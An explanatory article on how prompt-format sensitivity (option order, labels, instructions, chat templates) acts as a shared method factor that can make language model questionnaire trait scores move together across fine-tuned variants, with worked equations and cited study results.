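# Prompt-format sensitivity as a shared source of error in language model questionnaire scores

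## How language models are given questionnaires, and what a method factor is

Prompt-format sensitivity, or format sensitivity for short, is how much a language model's answers change when a question is presented differently but keeps the same meaning. A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on conversations, which is one kind of fine-tuning. Researchers give these models questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, score the answers by the usual rules and compare the scores of different models. The scores depend on both the content of the statements and how the prompt presents them. If fine-tuning changes a model's format sensitivity, its scores on unrelated traits can rise or fall together, and a reader can easily mistake that for a change in the model's character.

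Much of the personality work uses the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also lists scales for manipulativeness, aggression, mood and creative confidence. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) give these reasons for profiling models this way: everyday usability, assessing a model's propensity for risky or harmful choices, and using models as stand-ins for human participants.

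### One item as the model receives it

An item is one statement or question together with its answer options. As a complete prompt, it might look like this:

```
Decide how accurately the statement describes you.
Reply with one letter only.

Statement: Talk to a lot of different people at parties.

(A) Very inaccurate
(B) Moderately inaccurate
(C) Neither inaccurate nor accurate
(D) Moderately accurate
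(E) Very accurate

Answer:
```

The statement belongs to the Extraversion scale of the Mini-IPIP6, a short questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP). The IPIP's sample form for people has a longer introduction, with instructions to describe themselves as they generally are now and to compare themselves with people of their own sex and roughly their own age, and an assurance that their answers will stay confidential. The prompt above omits all of this and adds an instruction to reply with only a letter. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) made much the same additions to opinion-poll questions, labeling each option with a letter and adding an instruction to answer with one of the letters.

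A researcher can change six parts of this prompt and still be asking the same question.

| Part | In the example | An equivalent alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Item wording | "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" | "Chat with many different guests at parties" |
| Task instruction | Rate how accurately the statement describes you | Rate how much you agree with the statement |
| Option labels | A to E | 1 to 5, or I to V |
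| Option order | "Very inaccurate" first | "Very accurate" first |
| Separators | Brackets around letters, one option per line | A full stop after each letter, all options on one line |
| Chat template | Added by the model's software | Different markers, or extra hidden text |

A format is one complete setting of all six. Even a few versions of each element produce many formats. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, assembled five versions each of the item, the instruction, the option labels and a persona description (a short text that tells the model whom to portray). They drew most of these from published research and wrote the persona rewordings themselves. For the item "Is talkative", the paraphrases include "Has a lot to say" and "Is often chatting", and the label sets include ordinary numerals and the arbitrary labels x1 to x5. Combining these versions gives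 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for a single item and a single persona, even with the order of the options fixed.

Published studies differ in these details. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human survey answers, shows the statement "I am always prepared" with "Disagree" under the letter A and "Agree" under E. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, print survey questions with "Agree strongly" under A. A model biased toward the letter A would appear to disagree more in the first layout and agree more in the second.

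Swapping letters for numerals does not change the content. Paraphrases are harder to defend as equivalent in meaning, since someone who "has a lot to say" might still say little. Schwager and colleagues concede that nobody can verify equivalence exhaustively, so they settle for variations that a researcher might realistically have chosen.

The instruction can also assign a role. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), the system prompt (text placed before the conversation to set the model's behaviour) tells the model to act as a participant in a personality study, forbids it to mention being an AI, and requires the ratings as a machine-readable list. This has no real counterpart in human testing, where the form does not determine who fills it in. Schwager and colleagues point out that the prompt is part of both the measuring instrument and the respondent. Rewording a role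 counts as a change of format, but assigning a different role does not, because the question is then about somebody else.

Researchers can overlook the chat template because they never type it. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run open models, explains that even a chat model receives one continuous sequence of tokens. The template builds that sequence by wrapping each message in markers, such as one that opens the user's turn and one that signals the start of the model's reply. The guide shows two chat models that use different markers even though both were fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. Templates can also insert whole sentences. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), the template of the Qwen-2.5 models adds a default system prompt that names the model and its maker. The Qwen-3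 template omits this prompt but inserts an empty reasoning section when the user switches reasoning off. So two models may receive different formats even when a researcher pastes identical text into both. Forcing one template on both can itself affect the results, because, according to Hugging Face, the wrong markers make a model perform drastically worse.

### From answers to a trait score

The researcher then turns each answer into a number, using either the letter the model writes or the probabilities it assigns to the option letters. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) recorded the probability of each option letter as the next token, ignored all other tokens, and mapped the letters to whole numbers.

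Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. The IPIP scores forward-keyed items from 1 for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate". It reverses these values for reverse-keyed items, which is the same as subtracting the original value from 6. The IPIP then adds up the values. Other questionnaires, such as the Big Five Inventory, average them instead, which keeps the trait score on the original scale.

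The Mini-IPIP6 Extraversion scale has two items of each kind. In the table below, the first pair of number columns shows one respondent's answers and their scored values. The second pair shows what these become when every answer shifts one step toward "very accurate", regardless of the statement.

| Item | Keying | Answer | Scored | Pushed answer | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | forward | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
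| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | forward | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Trait score** | | | **3.25** | | **3.25** |

The push adds two points on the forward-keyed items and subtracts two on the reverse-keyed ones, so the trait score does not change. If the scale had consisted of only the first two items, the same push would have raised the score from 3 to 4.

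Test designers rely on this cancellation. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* says that the equal number of forward- and reverse-keyed items in each scale offsets a respondent's tendency to agree. The offset is unlikely to be exact. *Measuring single constructs by single items* notes that an exact offset would require both kinds of item to attract the same amount of indiscriminate agreement, and negations such as "don't" to make no difference. A tendency to agree also can't raise an answer that is already 5, the highest option. Meyer and colleagues observe that many widely used instruments contain few or no reverse-keyed items, which leaves them with little or no such protection.

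### Why researchers compare fine-tuned variants

Developers use fine-tuning to shape how a model behaves, and some publish documents describing the values and personality they want it to have. People may then want to know whether the training worked and what else it changed. A fine-tuned variant is a model made by further training a base or chat model. Variants of the same starting model differ in almost nothing but that further training, so a difference in their questionnaire scores looks like an effect of the training.

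Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models, some base models and others tuned with human feedback. Durmus and colleagues checked whether the amount of feedback training affected their results, because earlier work had tied it to changes on a wide range of personality and political measures. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses survey answers to measure how far a model is from human groups, and targeted fine-tuning to reduce that distance. Such a design relies on the questionnaire both to measure the initial distance and to test whether fine-tuning reduced it.

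Suppose someone compares ten fine-tuned variants and finds that those with higher agreeableness scores also have higher conscientiousness and openness scores. When scores on several traits change together across variants like this, it is called co-movement. The three scores share the same instruction, labels, option order and template, so the co-movement may reflect how each variant responds to that format. It may also be that training changed something general, perhaps a broad "good assistant" persona that shows up in each trait, or that a change in one trait brought the others along. Either of these effects of training could be an important finding for a safety evaluator, since it would mean that narrow training has wide effects on character.

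### Method variance

Campbell and Fiske (1959) described this problem in psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treated every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines a trait with a way of measuring that isn't specific to that trait. Differences between people's scores can come from the trait or the method, and the part that comes from the method is called method variance. A method factor is a single source of method variance shared by all traits measured the same way. It can make scores on unrelated traits correlate.

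One of their examples uses 1934 data on schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Classmates' ratings of *different* traits correlated between .63 and .78, while measures of the *same* trait by the two methods correlated only between .10 and .16. For example, rated honesty correlated .74 with rated courtesy but .12 with tested honesty. Part of this gap reflects the association test's poor reliability, which was only .28 to .42. But that would limit the cross-method correlations to about .5, and the observed values are far lower.

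Questionnaires have a version of this that psychologists call acquiescence, which is agreeing with statements regardless of their content. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* describes research on 10- to 20-year-olds in which some used 4 and 5 on a five-point scale far more often than 1 and 2, whatever the item, while others did the opposite. If two pupils are equally sociable and equally tidy but one habitually agrees, that pupil will score higher on both traits when the scales contain only forward-keyed items. Across a school, the two scales will then correlate even if sociable pupils are no tidier than the rest.

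In a comparison of fine-tuned variants, each variant corresponds to a pupil, and the questionnaire format corresponds to the method. A study that asks about every trait in one format produces only same-method correlations, which reached .78 among the classmates' ratings. Campbell and Fiske argued that such a high correlation always has two possible explanations, similar traits or a shared method, and that separating them requires both several traits and several methods. The obvious second method for a language model is a second format.

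They added that what counts as trait and what counts as method depends on the tester's purpose. Acquiescence, for example, is the trait of interest to someone who studies it. Likewise, an engineer may want to measure a language model's format sensitivity for its own sake, and it becomes an error only when someone interprets it as a trait such as extraversion.

### Noise, response bias and format sensitivity

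Meyer and colleagues write an answer as a sum of parts:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1 to 5 scale), and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, $b_i$ is the response bias, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. Without noise, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and a bias of +0.5 would answer 4.5 on forward-keyed items and 2.5 on reverse-keyed ones, because the trait moves the two answers in opposite directions from the midpoint while the bias raises both by 0.5.

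Random noise has no consistent direction. It makes a model answer 3 on one run and 4 on the next in the same format, and averaging over more runs and items reduces it. Researchers can remove most of the variation between runs by always taking the most probable answer, as Meyer and colleagues did. A model can then give perfectly repeatable answers and still have either of the other two problems.

A response bias is a tendency toward one end of the scale, or toward one option, whatever the item says. Acquiescence is one form. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its letter or number. Tjuatja and colleagues cite evidence that people answering written surveys also favour options near the top of the list. Because a response bias shifts answers in a consistent direction, repeating the question does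 not reduce it.

Format sensitivity is how much a model's answers change between formats that mean the same thing. The equation has no term for it because it describes answers given in a single format. Suppose the respondent above is a model, and switching from letters to numerals changes its bias from +0.5 to −0.5. Its answer to a forward-keyed item then drops from 4.5 to 3.5, even though the trait has not changed.

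Response bias and format sensitivity can occur independently. A model that agrees with every statement in every format has a large response bias and no format sensitivity. Reverse-keyed items would help correct for this bias, but averaging over formats would not. A model that tends to choose the first option listed leans toward disagreement when "very inaccurate" comes first and toward agreement when "very accurate" does. Its format sensitivity is large, yet its average bias over the two orders can be zero. A study that used only one of those orders would record a consistent bias in one direction, which would carry over into the trait score of any scale with unequal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. The researchers would have no way of telling that the order of the options had caused it.

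## How one change in format sensitivity can move every trait score

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one chat model into ten variants, and some become more likely than others to choose the first option listed. All ten answer the same questionnaire in the same format. The effect of this tendency on a variant's score depends on how strong the tendency is, which option the format lists first, and how many of the scale's items are reverse-keyed. A short equation separates these three factors.

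### The score equation

$$Y = \theta(v,t) + w(t)\,d(f)\,s(v) + e$$

$Y$ is the score of variant $v$ on trait $t$ in format $f$, and $\theta(v,t)$ is the score it would have if the format had no influence. The format's push, $d(f)$, is the number of scale steps by which the format moves an answer toward agreement in a variant with a sensitivity of 1. If $d$ is negative, the answer moves toward disagreement. The variant's format sensitivity, $s(v)$, multiplies this push, so answers from a variant with $s = 0.5$ move half as far. The term $e$ is random error. The product $d(f)\,s(v)$ in effect replaces the fixed response bias in Meyer and colleagues' equation for a single answer.

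The weight $w(t)$ equals $1 - 2p$, where $p$ is the share of reverse-keyed items in the scale, because scoring flips reverse-keyed answers. In a format with a push of 1, a variant with a trait level of 3.4 and a sensitivity of 0.5 answers forward-keyed items with 3.9 on average. It would answer reverse-keyed items with 2.6 without the push, but with the push it answers 3.1, which becomes 2.9 after flipping. A scale with three forward-keyed items and one reverse-keyed item therefore gives (3 × 3.9 + 2.9) / 4 = 3.65. With $p$ = 0.25 and $w$ = 0.5, the equation also gives 3.4 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 3.65. The weight is 1 for a scale with only forward-keyed items, 0 for a balanced scale and −1 for a scale with only reverse-keyed items.

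Suppose fine-tuning lowers a variant's sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.3 but doesn't change its traits. In a format with a push of +1, its scores fall by 0.5 on forward-only scales and by 0.25 on scales with a quarter of reverse-keyed items, while its scores on balanced scales don't change. In a format with a push of −1, its forward-only scores rise by 0.5. One research team could report that the training made the model less agreeable, less conscientious and less open, while a team that listed the options in reverse order could report the opposite.

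### Correlations from a single format

With many variants and one fixed format, the covariance of two traits $t$ and $u$ across the variants is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_t, Y_u) = \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_t, \theta_u) + w(t)\,w(u)\,d^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

as long as $s$ is unrelated to the traits and the errors in the two scores are independent. The left-hand term on the right side is the real relationship between the traits. The other term appears because the same $s$ enters both scores. The push is squared, so its direction makes no difference here. The average sensitivity drops out too, and only the differences between variants count. If fine-tuning changed the sensitivity of all ten variants by the same amount, every forward-only score would shift, but the shift would add nothing to the correlations among the ten.

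For example, suppose two unrelated traits each have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the variants, $s$ has a standard deviation of 0.4, $d$ is 1, and there is no error term. Each trait then contributes a variance of 0.09 to its score, and the push contributes 0.16 times the square of the weight.

| Keying of both scales | $w$ | Covariance from the push | Variance of each score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
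| Forward-keyed items only | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| A quarter reverse-keyed | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Half reverse-keyed | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

Error would lower the two positive correlations, because it adds to the variance of each score and nothing to their covariance.

The correlation of 0.64 depends heavily on the assumed spread of 0.4, which is illustrative. As a rough check, Schwager and colleagues measured the average distance between a model's answers to the same Big Five item under two equivalent prompts. Across 13 open models, this distance ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 scale steps, with a standard deviation of only about 0.14. Replacing 0.4 with 0.14 in the example lowers the forward-only correlation from 0.64 to 0.18. The comparison is loose because their distance also counts changes in the shape of the answer distribution, and the 13 models are not variants of one starting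 model. Meyer and colleagues, however, attribute most of the variation among 56 models to response bias, which would imply a correlation above 0.64.

The sign of the spurious correlation depends on the two weights. If one scale has only forward-keyed items and the other is three-quarters reverse-keyed, the weights are 1 and −0.5, and with the numbers above the two unrelated traits correlate at −0.44. Acquiescence has a similar effect among people. It suppresses correlations between items keyed in opposite directions, according to the *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*.

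The push can cancel out in the trait scores of balanced scales and still be present in the single answers, so a correlation of zero between those scales does not show that the variants are free of it. This happened with human respondents in the study of the Japanese Big Five Inventory-2. The inventory's scales are balanced, but modeling the item answers adequately still required an extra acquiescence factor.

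A format that pushes answers toward one end of the response scale can make two trait scores move together only if the variants differ in how strongly they follow the push and both trait scales have unequal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items.

### Answers that ignore the statement

A variant may also answer some items from the format alone, for instance by picking the first option regardless of the statement. Let $a(v)$ be the share of a variant's answers given this way. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice questions, states formally that if a model's choice is independent of the options' content, its chance of being right when the correct answer is in a given slot equals the rate at which it picks that slot, and these rates add up to one.

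On a rating scale it follows that such answers average out to the midpoint, provided the researcher uses each option order and its reverse equally often. If the slot picks average $c$ when the options run from 1 to 5, they average $6 - c$ when the options run from 5 to 1, and the mean of the two is 3 for any slot preference. The remaining share of answers, $1 - a$, still reflects the trait. The score averaged over balanced formats is therefore

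$$Y = m + (1 - a)(\theta - m)$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale. With $a = 0.3$, a trait of 4.2 yields a score of 3.84 and a trait of 1.8 yields 2.16.

Suppose the scale has only forward-keyed items and the variant always picks the first option when it ignores the statement. With "very inaccurate" first, the trait score of 4.2 becomes 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.24. With "very accurate" first, it becomes 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.44. Both orders shift the score toward the middle of the scale, and each also shifts it up or down depending on which option comes first. The up and down shifts cancel in the average of 3.84, leaving only the shift toward the middle.

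Reverse-keyed items don't protect against the pull toward the midpoint, because reversing an average of 3 gives 3 again. The pull can also appear when only one answer order is used. *SCOPE* (2025), which measured position bias in eight older models, found that Gemini 1.5-pro and Claude 3.5-sonnet chose the middle positions relatively often when a question had five options. On a five-point rating scale, the middle position is the neutral answer in both orders, so a bias like that would pull scores toward the midpoint in each format.

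When the pull toward the midpoint changes, trait scores on the same side of the midpoint move in the same direction, and scores on opposite sides move in opposite directions. Suppose a variant has an agreeableness of 4.2, a conscientiousness of 4.2 and a neuroticism of 1.8, and training makes it read the statements more carefully, so that $a$ falls from 0.3 to 0. Its agreeableness and conscientiousness scores would rise and its neuroticism score would fall. This would look like a general improvement in character, although none of the three traits had changed.

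The resulting correlation can be calculated the same way as for the push. Suppose $a$ averages 0.3 across the variants with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the traits vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two traits that average 4.2 then correlate at 0.24, while a trait that averages 4.2 and one that averages 1.8 correlate at −0.24. If either trait averages 3, the correlation is zero.

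Psychologists see the same effect when people fill in questionnaires without paying attention. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, use the example of a seven-point job satisfaction scale. Most workers are satisfied and answer above 4, while inattentive workers average about 4, which lowers the overall average. Inattentive answers can either weaken or strengthen correlations. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* notes that random picking may weaken correlations among items, whereas giving the same answer to everything may strengthen them. *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* cites an earlier argument by Credé that the direction depends partly on whether answers to each measure normally cluster at the low or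 the high end. The formula is consistent with these findings. Answers that ignore the content blur real differences between respondents, which weakens correlations, but they also shift averages toward the middle, which creates correlations between traits whose averages would otherwise be far from it.

The pull occurs only when variants differ in $a$ and traits have averages away from the midpoint. It does not depend on how the scales are keyed.

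### Greater use of the end points

Fine-tuning can also change how readily a variant chooses "very accurate" over "moderately accurate", and "very inaccurate" over "moderately inaccurate". If it does this across all items, it spreads trait scores outward. Writing $r(v)$ for the amount of extra spread gives

$$Y = m + (1 + r)(\theta - m)$$

With $r = 0.25$, a trait of 4.2 yields 4.5 and a trait of 1.8 yields 1.5.

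More extreme answers move a trait score only if the answers to its items lean to one side overall and have room left on the scale. Suppose a variant's answers to four items, after flipping, are 4, 4, 4 and 2, for a trait score of 3.5. If each answer moves to the nearest end point, they become 5, 5, 5 and 1, and the score rises to 4. Answers of 4, 4, 2 and 2 would become 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the score would stay at 3. A variant that already answers 5 throughout can't become more extreme, so its score would stay at 5.

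Models seem to differ in how often they choose the ends of a scale. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) asked eight models moral questions with seven-point scales and recorded how often each model's most probable answer was a 1 or a 7. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate, although it was the least confident of the eight, giving its favoured answer a probability of about 0.69. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its favoured answer a probability of 0.98 but spread its answers evenly over all seven positions. Extreme answers are thus not just a by-product of confidence. However, the eight models come from different developers, so the comparison does not show how much fine-tuning alone would change the rate of extreme answers.

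As with a tendency to agree, a preference for end points counts as format sensitivity only if its strength differs between equivalent formats.

The two formulas have the same shape, with a multiplier below 1 for the pull and above 1 for the spread. If training moves high scores up and low scores down, the variant may have started to choose more extreme options, or its answers may have started to depend on the statements. Measuring the extremeness of individual answers can help distinguish these explanations. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of value surveys in Europe, measures extremeness as the average distance of a respondent's answers from the midpoint, in either direction. If the variant used to pick the first option regardless of the statement, many of its answers were at an end point, so extremeness would tend to fall as its answers began to depend on the statements.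 If it started to choose end points more often, extremeness would rise.

### What each route predicts

| | Directional push | Pull to the midpoint | Spread to the end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differs between variants | Sensitivity $s$, in a format that favours one end | Share $a$ of answers that ignore the statement | Readiness to choose end points |
| Forward-only scales | All shift in one direction | All shift toward the midpoint | All shift away from the midpoint |
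| Balanced scales | No shift | Same as forward-only scales | Same as forward-only scales |
| Two traits correlate positively when | Both scales lean toward the same keying | Both averages lie on the same side of the midpoint | Both averages lie on the same side of the midpoint |

Answers recorded before reverse-scoring also help distinguish a push toward agreement from a pull toward the midpoint. The push raises both forward- and reverse-keyed answers. For a trait above the midpoint, the pull lowers the forward-keyed answers and raises the reverse-keyed ones.

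Both patterns appear in data from late 2026. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, had language models answer a Lithuanian work-psychology survey on behalf of 100 real employees and compared the answers with those of 263 people. They expressed the differences in standard deviations of the human acquiescence index, which is the average of the forward and reverse means. Among 47 ordinary text-generating models, the median was 1.20 below people on forward-keyed items and 1.40 above them on reverse-keyed items, as a pull to the midpoint would predict. Solar Decide Flash belongs to a new class of models that return a probability for each answer option instead of text. It scored 3.41 above people on forward-keyed items and 3.68 above them on reverse-keyed items, the pattern a strong push toward agreement would produce.

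People chose the midpoint 21% of the time and an end point 27% of the time. For the median text-generating model, the figures were 38% and 3%. With so few answers at the end points, blind picking of the first or last option can't have been common. The models mostly chose mild answers, so their answers were less spread out than people's. The study gave each model a profile of the employee to imitate and did not vary the format, so it shows that these patterns occur but not that format sensitivity causes them.

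It also found a pattern that can be mistaken for a pull to the midpoint. Microsoft-Decision-1 scored 0.85 below people on forward-keyed items and 6.20 above them on reverse-keyed ones. For "I usually resist new ideas", its average answer was 3.86, compared with 1.86 for people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suspect that the model misreads reversed and negated statements, answering most of them as if they were worded positively. A variant that did this with every reverse-keyed item would score exactly 3 on any balanced scale, because the errors on half the items would offset the correct answers on the other half. On balanced scales alone, this would look like an extreme pull to the midpoint. Forward-only scales can distinguish the two, because the misreading would not affect scores on them.

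### Strong assumptions in the equation

The score equation is a model built for explanation. It did not come from fitting data, and it simplifies a good deal.

The term $s(v)\,d(f)$ assumes that each format pushes all variants in the same direction and that variants differ only in how strongly they follow it. This looks wrong for models from different families. Schwager and colleagues found that Qwen models reacted most to the task instruction and Llama models to the option labels. The direction also varies. In *SCOPE*, the ChatGPT and Llama models favoured the first of four options, while Claude 3-haiku favoured the last. The assumption is easier to defend for variants of one starting model. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), fine-tuning on bar-exam questions shrank Llama 2's preference for option C and Llama 3's preference for option D. Each model's preference kept its direction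 but weakened as the number of training examples grew, as $s(v)\,d(f)$ implies. But bar-exam questions have correct answers, and training on them may reduce a letter preference more reliably than other kinds of fine-tuning do.

The format's effect on answers also has to be the same whatever the items are about. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, tested something close to this by applying 50 paraphrases of the question "which of these two do you prefer?" to pairs of names, cities and numbers. Paraphrases that made Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to choose the first-presented name tended to make it more likely to choose the first-presented city too, so part of the effect seems to come from the wording. But the size of the order effect depended on the subject. GPT-5 Mini chose the first-presented name 51% of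 the time and the first-presented city only 39% of the time.

Measurements of models' internal activity offer indirect support. *From Stories to Features* (2026) derived vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from this activity and compared them across prompt formats. The ten most common directions accounted for 71–75% of the movement between formats (measured as squared length), compared with the 0.2–0.3% expected if each concept had moved in its own random direction. A shared internal shift like this could produce a shared push on the answers, but the study's result concerns concept vectors, not questionnaire scores. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias was most stable within one inventory and less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. A single $s$ is therefore a safer assumption for the five scales of one Big Five questionnaire than for a mixed battery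 of tests.

The equation adds the push to the trait without accounting for the ends of the scale. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* argues that, among people, acquiescence can't affect all items equally when some have averages close to an end point. The equation also treats the format's effect as a single quantity, $d(f)$. In Schwager and colleagues' data, interactions between parts of the prompt left much of the variation unexplained, so adding up the separate effects of labels, order and wording is unlikely to give $d(f)$.

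The assumption that sensitivity is unrelated to the traits is perhaps the most likely to fail. Training that makes a model follow instructions more closely could plausibly change both its agreeableness and its reaction to formats. If sensitivity is correlated with the traits, the covariance gains two more terms, $w(u)\,d\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_t, s)$ and $w(t)\,d\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_u, s)$. The direction of the push now matters because $d$ is not squared in these terms. In the forward-only example, suppose each trait correlates at 0.5 with $s$ while the two traits remain unrelated to each other. The correlation between the scores then rises from 0.64 to 0.76 when the format's push is +1 and drops to 0.31 when it is −1.

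The example also assumed that the traits are unrelated, which may rarely be true of fine-tuned variants. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 19 traits across 73 to 89 prompted and fine-tuned variants of each of three base models. The traits grouped into the same three factors for every base model. Some of the shared movement in trait scores may therefore be a real effect of training, and a change in format sensitivity would add to it.

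A tendency shared by many questionnaires can also come from the items' content. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models with one neutral prompt template, and a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Because the study used only one template, some of that shared variance could be a method factor. But human ratings of the items' content explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly, and in which direction, answers to each item tracked the component. Models high on the component tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. A shift in answers unrelated to the items' meaning would not produce this pattern.

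## Which format changes shift questionnaire answers, and by how much

Changing the option order, option labels or task instruction usually shifts a model's questionnaire answers more than rewording the items does. There is little evidence on separators, and none of the main experiments varies the chat template.

Most published figures are for single items, while a trait score averages several. Suppose a new format moves each of eight answers by 0.6 scale steps. If all eight move toward agreement, the score on a scale with no reverse-scored items rises by 0.6. If each answer moves up or down at random, the shifts largely cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.2. The change in a trait score can't exceed the average size of the changes in its items, and it may be much smaller.

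### Four prompt parts in one experiment

Schwager and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of prompt parts. They gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, to 13 open models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered in the role of five different people, using the 625 prompts described earlier for every person and item. These prompts vary the person's description, the instruction, the item and the option labels. The team recorded the probability of every answer option instead of a single choice.

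They compared prompts using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution of answers into the other. Movement is the amount of probability multiplied by the number of scale steps it moves. If a model is certain of 4 under one prompt and splits evenly between 4 and 5 under another, half the probability moves one step and the distance is 0.5. If it is certain of 3 under the first and splits evenly between 2 and 4 under the second, all the probability moves one step and the distance is 1, although the average answer is 3 both times.

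The average distance, about half a step to one step, did not fall with model size in every family:

| Smallest and largest model of each family | Big Five Inventory | Short Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B and 8B | 0.82 and 0.58 | 0.80 and 0.72 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 1.05 and 0.58 | 1.06 and 0.73 |
| Ministral-3, 3B and 14B | 0.50 and 0.59 | 0.52 and 0.74 |
| Gemma-4, E2B and E4B | 0.54 and 0.64 | 0.82 and 0.88 |

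The team then changed one of the four prompt parts at a time. In most models, changing the instruction or the labels shifted answers more than rewording the item or the person's description. A small effect did not always mean that a model was stable. Llama-3.2-1B hardly reacted to some changes, which Schwager and colleagues attributed to the model failing to process those parts of the prompt at all. Models that followed the answer format could also be unstable. Qwen3-8B put 99.9% of its probability on valid labels, but its average distance on the Big Five was still 0.63.

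They also asked how large the format effects were compared with the differences between the five people. For each item, they calculated the share of the variation in answers that each component explains, written $R^2$, and combined these shares:

$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{R^2_{\text{description}} + R^2_{\text{instruction}} + R^2_{\text{item}} + R^2_{\text{labels}}}{R^2_{\text{description}} + R^2_{\text{instruction}} + R^2_{\text{item}} + R^2_{\text{labels}} + R^2_{\text{person}}}$$

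If the four prompt parts together explain 25% of the variation and the choice of person explains 20%, the artifact share is 0.25 / 0.45, or 56%. Many Big Five items had artifact shares above 50%, some even in the 14-billion-parameter models. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item's artifact share was between 80% and 100% in most models.

A high artifact share can reflect strong format effects or a weak signal. One description is of a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and late-night coding, and sometimes puts off financial reviews, which gives a model little basis for rating manipulativeness. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may contain too little about the traits. The percentages also don't apply to a comparison of fine-tuned variants, where the signal is the difference between variants rather than between five fictional people. The ranking of the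 prompt parts probably transfers better, at least for models of this size, but it has a large gap because the team never reversed the order of the options.

### Option order

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested the effect of reversing the answer options on nine models, using 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They altered the questions in ten ways and asked every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews. All nine models chose the first answer more often when the reversal moved it to last place. The increase ranged from 5% to about 2,000%, with a median of 82%. The largest increase, in Llama 3.1 8B, was possible only because the model had rarely chosen that answer when it came first.

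Reversing the order left the answers unchanged for 69% of the questions in Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% in Llama 3.3 70B, 8% in Llama 3.1 8B and none in Llama 3.2 1B. This test is strict because the 25 answers must have exactly the same distribution before and after. A model that answers partly at random will fail it even if order has no effect, and the smaller models did answer more randomly.

It is also unclear whether the models tended to choose the last answer listed or a particular number. In Rupprecht and colleagues' printed example, each answer keeps its number, so "4=Not important at all" moves near the top of the list. But they describe a procedure that renumbers the list, so 1 still comes first.

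Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the effect of renumbering the answer options. They put 180 four-option survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, once with 1 meaning "Very important" and once with 1 meaning "Not at all important". They rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the averages. The shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. On a four-option scale, 0.114 is about a third of the distance between adjacent options. The true shifts may be larger, because the paper's printed formula, taken literally, halves the difference between two conditions of equal size.

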